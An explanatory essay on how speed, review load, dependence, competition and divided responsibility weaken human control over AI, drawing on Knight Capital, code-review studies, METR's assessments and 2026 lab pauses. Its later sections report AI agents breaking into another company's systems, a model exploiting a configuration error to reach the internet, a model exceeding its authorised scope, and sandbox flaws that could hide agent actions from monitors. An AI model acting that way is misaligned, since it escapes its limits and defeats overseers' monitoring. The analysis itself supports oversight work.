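A well-known case of fast action involved ordinary software, not AI. Knight Capital was an American brokerage whose automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. According to *SEC Charges Hedge Fund With Violations of Market Access Rule*, Knight moved a section of the router's code in 2005 and broke an old function that it no longer meant to use but had left in place. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. Feldman's case brief *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* reports that a technician failed to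 copy the code to one of the servers and that no second technician checked.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders for the new programme set off the old function on that server. The function could not detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. Within 45 minutes the router sent four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight traded more than 397 million shares, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). Knight lost more than $460 million, which brought it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

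The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes Knight's response. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse by activating the old function on those servers too.

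The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute, though the actual rate was uneven because part of the loss came when Knight sold shares it had bought by mistake. If a firm can survive a loss L and is losing v a minute, its window to respond is W = L / v minutes once the losses begin. At Knight's average rate, a firm that could bear a loss of $50 million would have just under five minutes. Traders can notice a flood of orders and switch off a router in that time, but engineers are unlikely to find a seven-year-old fault.

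Speed was therefore only part of the problem. Knight had about an hour and a half between the first email and its first losses. Even after the market opened, somebody could have disconnected the router without knowing what was wrong. Knight had technical control but used it late. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale lists among the lessons a control that halts a system when it behaves abnormally. Because this limit is set in advance, staff don't have to understand the fault before the system stops.

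Staff could take even longer to understand what an AI trader was doing. Sending four million orders to fill 212 was plainly a mistake, but a capable AI system might place strange orders for good reasons, much as AlphaGo played a move that commentators mistook for an error. Staff who stopped the system every time it surprised them would also block its best trades.

### Two thousand decisions and five reviewers

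Five reviewers who spend 30 minutes on each decision and work eight hours a day can handle 5 × 16 = 80 decisions. If an AI system makes 2,000 decisions a day, they can review 80 / 2,000 = 4% of them properly. Or they can look at every decision for

5 × 8 × 3,600 / 2,000 = 72 seconds

A full review of everything would need 125 reviewers.

Suppose 1% of the decisions, or 20 a day, are bad. Reviewers who check 80 random decisions a day without making a mistake catch 0.8 bad ones on average. A glance at every decision would catch more if it revealed even 5% of the bad ones. But hurried people also reject good decisions, as Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers did. If the reviewers spend 72 seconds on each decision and reject 10% of good and bad alike, they stop two bad decisions a day and block 198 good ones.

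Reviewers catch more bad decisions if they know where to look. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend restricting what a system can do without further authorisation and directing reviewers to the decisions with the greatest potential impact. If a filter places half the bad decisions among the 80 it selects, careful reviewers catch ten a day. But they still need to check a few of the other 1,920 at random to find out what the filter misses.

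A random sample also lets reviewers estimate the system's error rate. After 20 working days they have examined 1,600 decisions. If 16 were bad, they can estimate the error rate at 1%, give or take about half a percentage point, and insist on a better system if that is too high. High volume therefore removes control over individual decisions well before it removes control over the system. Control over the system may satisfy the bank that runs it, but it does little for an applicant the bank has wrongly refused.

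The organisation could also make every decision wait for a full review. The queue would grow by 1,920 decisions a day, and after one working week it would hold 9,600, enough to occupy the reviewers for 120 working days. Managers would face pressure to let decisions through unreviewed, and reviewers would then find many of the bad ones after the damage was done.

### A company that doubled its output

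Software companies have met this problem early, because programmers normally review one another's code before adding it to a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which other people can examine before somebody merges it.

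The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46 times, to AI itself, because output was also rising for other reasons.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

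| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers approved most of the extra pull requests without comment, as one would expect from the 72-second calculation.

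But quality did not collapse. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and developers' colleagues were as likely to judge AI-written changes worth merging as other changes. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix within two weeks of an AI-written change than to open a new feature. These findings count against a simple story in which people stop reading the code and the product stops working.

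These measures are coarse. A reviewer who approves everything also produces a high merge rate, and the share of changes that are reverted can fall just because the total grows. The measures don't capture outages, hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The company also did not assign AI use at random. Still, the result makes sense given the window for correcting errors. Programmers can usually undo a bad change, and automatic tests catch some mistakes in minutes, so a company can review less and still correct many errors in time. An agency that used the same method to decide whom to deport could not rely on quick tests or easy reversal.

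Evidence from AI developers is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a minority of very productive people cause it. Among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. Humans already reviewed these contributors' work less often before AI agents came into use, so the agents cannot explain all of the difference.

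### Models that change before anyone has checked them

For the rate at which systems themselves change, Sienicki and Sienicki give a second inequality, which they call control lag:

τ_capability < τ_response

τ_capability is the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems, and τ_response is the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. Dividing τ_response by τ_capability gives the number of further changes that occur while people respond to the first.

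Sienicki and Sienicki warn that lag alone does not prove that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may cover a change and a developer can postpone deployment until the response is ready. They think lag becomes worrying when developers repeatedly deploy consequential changes before anyone can assess or constrain the effects.

Anthropic's models changed quickly in 2026. The company brought out Opus 4.6 in February, followed by Mythos and Fable models and then Opus 5.5 in September. It also finished training three models that it used internally, in July, in August or September, and in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Checking and lawmaking took longer:

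| Process | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Successive frontier releases by Anthropic | February to September 2026 | at most 2½ months apart on average |
| Completion of Anthropic's three internal models | July to October 2026 | 1 to 2 months apart |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace, with publication | 12 August to 5 November 2026 | 12 weeks |
| From the cut-off date of Anthropic's risk report to METR's published review | 15 July to 5 November 2026 | 16 weeks |
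| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk AI, from proposal to application | April 2021 to December 2027 | more than 6½ years |

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The report covered events up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now "seems like quite a while".

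Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold Anthropic set for itself as the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. The company said in the August report that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold.

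In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By then Anthropic had finished training two newer models. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions.

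The July case fits the warning from Sienicki and Sienicki, since the lag was real but METR still considered the risk low. But outsiders waited sixteen weeks to learn this, and they would have waited just as long for a worse verdict. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such delay a choice, because nothing in the science stops a developer from waiting for the check. They want laboratories to publish how long they take to build alongside how long they take to check. However, a company that waits alone may fall behind its rivals, so the industry as a whole is freer to wait than any one company.

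Even people who only describe AI struggle to keep up with it. In an October 2025 article listed in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues explained why rapid progress had forced an early update to their annual International AI Safety Report.

Legislation lags further behind, but it does not need to keep up with each model. At one model every two and a half months, a company could release about 32 models between the proposal of the EU's high-risk rules and their application. A duty to give human overseers a way to halt the system would apply to all of them. Lag does more harm to rules that depend on what a particular model can do, such as a list of permitted uses based on last year's tests.

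### How much AI speeds up AI research

The intervals could shrink further if AI accelerates the research that produces new AI models. The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, with access to internal test scores, data on training and about 15 staff.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces its main conclusions. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that a faster growth in training compute, the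 computing power used to train models, does not explain the change. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI.

METR tentatively puts that share at about 80%, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If this means 80% of the added pace, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, compared with 2 times with it.

The doubling is best treated as a rough estimate. Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR discloses that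 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish largely accepted the findings. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying the details could show competitors how to go faster. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

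Some figures from inside Anthropic are far higher. Contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa inferred from this that coding agents alone more than double an individual researcher's productivity. In informal polls in October, staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times faster. According to Infobae, METR considered those polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

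A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how a speed-up of 12 and one of 2 could both be true. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With k = 12, the total speed-up is 2 when s is about 55%. Even if AI did that 55% of the work instantly, the speed-up would rise only to 2.2, because the other 45% would take as long as before. To go much faster, the company would have to hand over some of the remaining work too, or find another way to shorten it.

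### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, and the successor does the same. A doubled pace does not show that this has begun. Suppose each new model makes researchers 25% faster, so work that took five months takes four. If the next improvement needs 25% more work than the last, it takes five months again, and the pace stays constant however much AI contributes. If it needs only 10% more work, the intervals shrink from five months to 4.4, then 3.9, then 3.4. If that pattern never stopped, infinitely many generations of models would fit into about 42 months, so something would eventually have to slow it down.

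One year of faster progress at one company fits either pattern. METR found that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish reads METR's report as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had placed the stage at which models build and train their successors in an unspecified future year. Sienicki and Sienicki add that finishing one task faster does not necessarily shorten the whole cycle, because experiments, hardware production, data and organisational decisions may hold it up.

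Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) doubted that a feedback loop explained Anthropic's recent gains. It suggested that the company might have caught up after lagging behind its rivals, or might have used an unusually large amount of computing power in one round of training. The lower figure of 1.4 in METR's comparison with other laboratories leaves some room for the first explanation. But METR's later findings make the second less likely, and Todd has since pointed out that if Anthropic's data were extrapolated, its model Claude would be leading internal research by mid-2027.

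thezvi is more alarmed, and argues that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, which supports him to some extent. However, METR also said that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and that it was not confident in its current view. As of November 2026, then, METR had found a substantial acceleration, but nobody had shown one that sustains itself.

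If the doubling is real, it already matters for control, because an 11-week assessment now spans as much progress as a 22-week assessment did before. Evaluators would have to work twice as fast to be no further behind than before. Rodriguez similarly argues that each faster round leaves less time to verify a model before it helps build the next.

### Whether institutions can speed up too

Institutions can also use AI to respond faster, and some already do. The company that He and colleagues studied handled its large volume of AI-written code largely through AI review. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that defenders in computer security can use AI to find weaknesses, watch networks and respond to attacks. The river authority could run a second forecasting model that wakes the duty engineer within a minute of an odd reading. These improvements weaken any claim that AI must act faster than the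 institutions around it can respond.

AI tools that help an organisation respond faster work best for noticing problems and carrying out a technical response. Using AI to understand a problem faster is riskier. If the economy ministry asks an AI system to reduce a four-hundred-page plan to two pages, the minister saves days of reading, but the summary helps her only if it is accurate, and someone has to be able to tell whether it is. The ministry may act fast enough but give up some of its ability to assess the evidence.

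Amdahl's law applies to legislatures as well. Suppose officials spend six months researching and drafting a law, and consultation, negotiation, votes and legal challenges take another 24. If AI makes the research and drafting 12 times faster, the law takes 24.5 months instead of 30. To gain much more, the legislature would have to shorten the other steps, and what it would lose depends on what people do during those steps.

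Consulting the people affected by a decision takes time because they have to work out what they think. If the health ministry plans to close a maternity ward, AI can translate the plan into twenty languages and sort ten thousand replies overnight. But nearby residents still need time to hear about the closure, find out how they would reach the next hospital and talk to their neighbours. If the ministry allows four days for comments, it will hear mostly from organisations that employ people to write them. It could ask an AI system to predict what residents would say, and the predictions might be good on average. But they might miss something only locals know, such as a bridge that floods every November, and even accurate predictions would not give residents a say.

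An AI system can draft a compromise in minutes, but each negotiator has to take it back to people who will lose something by it. If a party leader accepts a deal without asking her members, they may not vote for it. Negotiators also use the time to see whether the others keep their earlier promises, which they cannot do until those promises fall due.

Some legal delays protect no one. If a case waits fourteen months only because no judge is free, a court would lose little by using AI to clear the backlog. But a defendant needs time to read the case against her, find a witness and prepare an answer. If a court cut that time to decide faster, it would hear less of the evidence.

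Institutions can act before they finish deliberating. A court, for example, can issue a temporary order within hours and hear the full case months later. The order only has to keep a good decision possible, so it can rest on less evidence than the final ruling, provided that the court can lift it without much harm. An order that delays the release of a new model is easier to lift without much harm than one that shuts down a model hospitals already use.

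Kornbluh describes ways to speed up the slow steps. A plan from US Senator Mark Kelly would give agencies six months to publish AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. She also wants laws to include default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline, like those Congress wrote for hazardous waste. Such defaults remove the advantage of stalling. But legislators have to agree on them beforehand, so some of the negotiation just happens earlier, and a badly written default could bind everyone for years. Six months may also be too short to understand the hazard.

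An organisation that cannot respond any faster may still be able to give itself more time. A developer can hold back a model until evaluators have finished, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The economy ministry could pay suppliers for a clause that lets it leave the battery contracts within two years, but leaving would cost more with every factory that opens and every worker who retrains.

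## When overruling an AI costs too much

People may notice an AI system's bad decision in time to change it, convince everyone whose agreement they need, and still leave it in place because changing it would cost more. If leaving a bad decision in place costs an organisation L and overruling it costs S, the organisation has a reason to overrule it only when L > S. It will therefore leave any mistake that costs less than S uncorrected, however obvious. As S rises, people leave larger mistakes uncorrected, even though their formal authority stays the same.

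S rises when an organisation can no longer do the work without the system, and when rivals would profit from an interruption. Divided responsibility can block a correction even when the organisation would lose little by making it, because the people involved can warn about the system but not stop it.

### Dependence

Suppose an ambulance service receives 40 emergency calls an hour, and an AI system decides which ambulance goes to each. Eight dispatchers used to do this by hand, each handling five calls an hour. The service now keeps two on duty for unusual calls. The operations director learns that an update has made the system misjudge traffic, so ambulances are arriving three minutes late all over the region. She understands the fault, her board agrees with her, and the off switch works. But if she turned the system off, the two dispatchers could handle only ten calls an hour and the queue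 would grow by 30 every hour, so she leaves it on.

When eight dispatchers were on duty, switching off the AI system would have meant a hard shift. Staffing decisions that probably looked sensible at the time took that option away from her, and the AI system did nothing to resist her.

She would have more control if the fault were smaller. If the system misjudged only one district with two calls an hour, her dispatchers could take over that district and leave the rest to the system. People who depend on a system therefore lose control over the whole system before they lose control over particular decisions. When the volume of decisions is high, they lose control over particular decisions first. Taking over a single district is possible only if the software allows it, which is worth checking before buying.

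The service could also keep a second supplier's AI system on standby, so that it would still depend on AI but not on a single product. The standby wouldn't help if both suppliers had built on the same underlying model and their systems shared a fault. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures can become correlated in this way when essential institutions share models, infrastructure or decision procedures.

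### Competition

An organisation that could manage without its AI system may still be afraid to overrule it. Suppose two banks lend to small firms, and each can have staff review its AI system's lending decisions or let the system decide alone. The market is worth $24 million a year, and the banks split it evenly if they make the same choice. An automated bank answers applicants in minutes, so if only one bank automates, it takes $6 million of business from the other. Review costs a bank $2 million a year, and going without it costs $5 million in bad loans. The table gives each bank's yearly profit in millions of dollars, with Bank A's first.

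| | Bank B reviews | Bank B automates |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A reviews | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
| Bank A automates | 13, 4 | 7, 7 |

Whatever Bank B does, Bank A earns $3 million more by automating: $13 million instead of $10 million if Bank B doesn't automate, and $7 million instead of $4 million if it does. The same is true for Bank B. So both automate and earn $7 million each, although they would each earn $10 million if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

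Let r be the cost of review, e the cost of the errors that review would prevent, and s the business that a bank gains by automating alone. Both banks prefer that neither automates if e > r, and each automates anyway if s > e − r. They are therefore trapped when

0 < e − r < s

Here e − r is 3 and s is 6. The result also assumes that the banks choose once and independently, cannot make a binding agreement, and each care only about their own profit, and that customers reward speed.

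Real banks compete every year and can often see what their rivals do. Suppose each bank reviews as long as the other does, and automates permanently once the other stops. A bank that stops reviewing first gains $3 million in the first year and loses $3 million in every later year. It does better to keep reviewing if it values each year's profit at least half as much as the previous year's, which most businesses do. But if one year's lead lets a company take the market permanently, its rival cannot retaliate. Some people expect the race to automate AI research to work this way, though nobody knows whether it will.

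A fine of more than $3 million a year for automating would also change the result, because each bank would then earn more by reviewing, whether or not the other automated.

The trap disappears in a less welcome way if the errors mostly harm other people. Suppose the system mostly makes mistakes by refusing good applicants, which costs the bank only $1 million. If both banks automate, each earns $11 million, and neither wants to go back. The applicants would like a change but don't get to choose. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, see this pattern in social media, where those who moved first got the benefits and people with little say suffered the harms. They also cite the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz on steam power. Factory owners resisted safety rules, arguing that the technology was changing too fast for such rules,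 and exploding boilers were still killing people regularly at the start of the twentieth century.

Despite competition, each bank still controls its own lending, because it can choose to review and earn $4 million. But neither bank alone can ensure that both review. If a reviewing bank lost money instead, it would eventually have to automate or close, and would then lose control over its own lending too.

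### Divided responsibility

An organisation may need several people's agreement to stop a system. Suppose the ambulance service requires five managers to approve a shutdown, and each would approve a justified one 80% of the time. If their judgements are independent, all five would approve a justified shutdown only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Rosenbacke and colleagues point to rocket launches, where the launch director asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. If five stations each independently objected to a dangerous launch 80% of the time, at least one would object 99.97% of the time.

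Under that rule, if each of the five stations independently objects to 5% of safe launches, together they hold up about 23% of them. A delayed rocket can usually fly another day, but an ambulance service that let any one manager halt dispatch would put callers at risk. Organisations sometimes have good reasons to make a system hard to stop, so they need to decide for each system whether a wrong stop or a missed one would do more harm.

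People can also be less likely to stop an AI system when others have the power to stop it too. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose that whoever stops the system loses half as much as she would if nobody stopped it. In Diekmann's model, someone who is the only person able to stop it always does. With two people, each hoping the other will act, there is a 25% chance that neither does. With ten, the chance that nobody acts is 46%.

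Sometimes nobody knows there is an AI agent to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an agent as an instruction that keeps running after the person who gave it has moved on. The agent stores the instruction but not its purpose, so that person's successor may be unable to tell whether it is still needed. In a 2026 survey they cite, 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents running, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down agents they no longer needed. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the numbers are rough.

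### Gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It distinguishes explicit means of control, such as voting and consumer choice, from the less visible influence people have because institutions need them to take part to function. A government that relies on taxes from wages loses revenue if workers strike. If it gets the same money from a few data-centre operators, it loses much less in a general strike. People would then depend on AI while institutions depended less on people, so people would lose much of their power to enforce their wishes by refusing to take part.

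According to Kulveit and colleagues, the effects in the economy, culture and the state may reinforce one another, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters economic and political behaviour. As a result, humans could permanently lose influence without any sudden takeover by AI.

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen was "very far from convinced". He asks when humans were ever in control, and expects AI to be fairly decentralised, with many owners and many checks. He notes that a lone individual has never had any bargaining power against a society united against her, but that societies hardly ever unite like that. He sees no real argument that a critical mass of AI systems would collude against people. This is a good reply to fears of a coordinated takeover, and decentralisation does protect people from a single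 ruler. But it does little to help them out of a race. The two banks end up worse off without colluding, and an agreement would be harder to reach with more banks.

Tom Davidson, an AI risk researcher, argues in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment story depend on misaligned AI, which pursues aims its users do not share, or on a few people gaining power over everyone else. Loyal AI advisers could invest people's money and warn them of what was coming. Davidson also finds it puzzling that political leaders and chief executives would not coordinate once they saw the problem.

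In *Also very rough response*, Jan Kulveit answered that AI systems inside a government would serve the institution, and that the people nominally in charge might end up approving whatever the institution did. His example is the British monarchy. Customs collectors have worked in the king's name since about the 13th century, but the king, who once had a lot of say over the money, now has almost none. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and rebels overthrew James II. Another of the paper's authors replied to Davidson's puzzle that there is no obviously right way to divide the gains from cooperation, so leaders may fail to agree even when all of them would benefit.

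The payoff table supports part of each position. A perfectly loyal adviser would tell Bank A to automate, because automating earns more whatever Bank B does. The race can therefore happen without misaligned AI. But the adviser would also tell the bank to look for an enforceable agreement, and might help write one, so Davidson's case is strongest where rivals can make and check such agreements.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that these scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. They may even react before the harm arrives, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they expect it to fail. People's expectations of advanced AI could cause a similar social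 rupture, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

The objection makes a smooth and unnoticed decline less plausible. But people who oppose the decline need the power to stop it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that power to weaken. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics keep expecting another part of society to solve the problem. States can regulate the economy, culture can influence states, and economic power can shape culture, but all of them may come to rely less on people at the same time. The timing of a backlash may therefore matter as much as whether one occurs.

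### Competition between states

States have no authority above them that could fine whoever automates first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states compete because they need security, and that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change this. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi summarises their argument that people hand over control voluntarily because anyone who does not use AI as fully as possible becomes uncompetitive.

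Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence modelled on nuclear deterrence. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. They might secretly damage its training runs or, in the extreme case, attack its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, and that states could make it more stable by agreeing on clear steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

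Sabotage would work like the fine on the banks. The threat deters a state when q × d > g, where g is what the state expects to gain from racing ahead, q is the probability that rivals would sabotage it, and d is the damage they would do. Most of thezvi's objections concern q and d. Rivals may not notice an attempt to build superintelligence, may not believe it matters, or may not risk a war over it. North Korea gambled correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme. Developers can also keep backups, so sabotage may delay them by only a few months. Sabotage may also get harder as AI takes over more of the work and the checking. These objections are strong reasons not to rely on MAIM alone, though even a modest risk of sabotage might discourage a cautious government.

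MAIM also fails to address much of the erosion of control. It targets a sudden bid for dominance, but armies could hand command tasks to AI one at a time without provoking anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues list meaningful human control over AI-assisted command among their "wicked problems", which are open-ended and have no purely technical solution.

In *AI as Strategist*, the political scientist Michael Mazarr (2026) describes what such a command might be like. His chapter, listed by the research organisation RAND, shares its title with the paper by Gans but concerns rivalry between states. Mazarr imagines governments that let AI models manage this rivalry and then become afraid to take back control, because the other side's models act at machine speed. He ran strategic scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and had the models respond to one another's moves. The exercises suggested a future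 with dozens of moves a day, in which even models that recognise the danger of escalation could move towards conflict.

If each side made 48 moves a day, a cabinet that suspended its AI system for six hours to confer would leave 12 of the other side's moves unanswered. Its ministers could stop the system at any time, but they might not dare to unless the other side stopped too.

Mazarr calls his evidence anecdotal, and exercises between models cannot show how frightened a president would be. He also concedes that leaders may be too arrogant, and too unsure of the results, ever to hand over strategy completely. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, objects more generally to this kind of prediction. He says new military technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it. The banks show that everyone can adopt a technology freely and still regret it. But states have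 sometimes agreed to reverse course, as in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

### What the AI laboratories did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped from its policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The payoff table would predict this change, since the company now promises caution only when caution would not let a rival overtake it.

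When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the leaders hold that the pace is too fast and that none of them can slow down alone. Amodei added that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

Existing spending commitments add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. If the company paid the full amount evenly over five years, it would owe about $2 billion a week whether or not it was training anything. A pause in training would waste only part of this, because the same chips can serve customers.

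Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic each unilaterally stopped some of their work in 2026, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into another company's systems in July. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

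OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the pause lasted 11 days and also covered the company's internal use of those models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

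These decisions show that a laboratory can stop its own work. They are also evidence against deep dependence, because OpenAI went 11 days without using its best models internally, although it could presumably fall back on older ones. The shelved release is probably the strongest evidence, since OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks.

But the pauses were too short for a rival to gain much. Anthropic's frontier releases came at most two and a half months apart on average, and 11 days is about a seventh of that. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, since another break-in could have led to lawsuits and tighter regulation. In the banks' terms, e was high and s was low, so stopping was the better choice. Nobody has yet tested whether a laboratory would hold back for a year while its competitors carried on, the case that Anthropic's February change concerns.

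OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October. It had used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including some that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws and found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a pilot review they had done earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

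OpenAI showed that it could stop, and then decided for itself when it was safe to start again. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor with the power to stop a laboratory's work.

### When dependence becomes irreversible

Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only when humanity has lost its influence and has no realistic way to restore it. They do not count delegation to AI as permanent disempowerment while people keep the right to decide, other ways to do the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Most organisations that depend on AI are far from meeting this demanding standard for permanent disempowerment.

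The ambulance service shows how the way back can get longer. Suppose it needs five employees to cover each post around the clock, so it once had 40 dispatchers for eight posts and now has 10 for two. If every trained dispatcher can train one newcomer a year, the number doubles each year. Let N be the number the service needs, n the number it still has and t the time it takes to train one. The time to rebuild is then roughly

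T = t × log₂(N / n)

With 10 dispatchers left, the service needs two years to rebuild its staff. With five it needs three years, and with one a little over five. With none, it can't train anyone and has to borrow instructors from another region. If every region has let its dispatchers go, there are no instructors to borrow. A single service can therefore nearly always reverse its dependence with enough time and effort, but doing so becomes much harder if all services automate together.

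Even a two-year rebuild leaves the director some control if she can keep the AI system running in the meantime. Callers would wait three extra minutes for two more years, and some might die as a result, but the service would regain its alternative to the AI. If the fault were so dangerous that she had to switch off the system today, the two-year plan would be useless.

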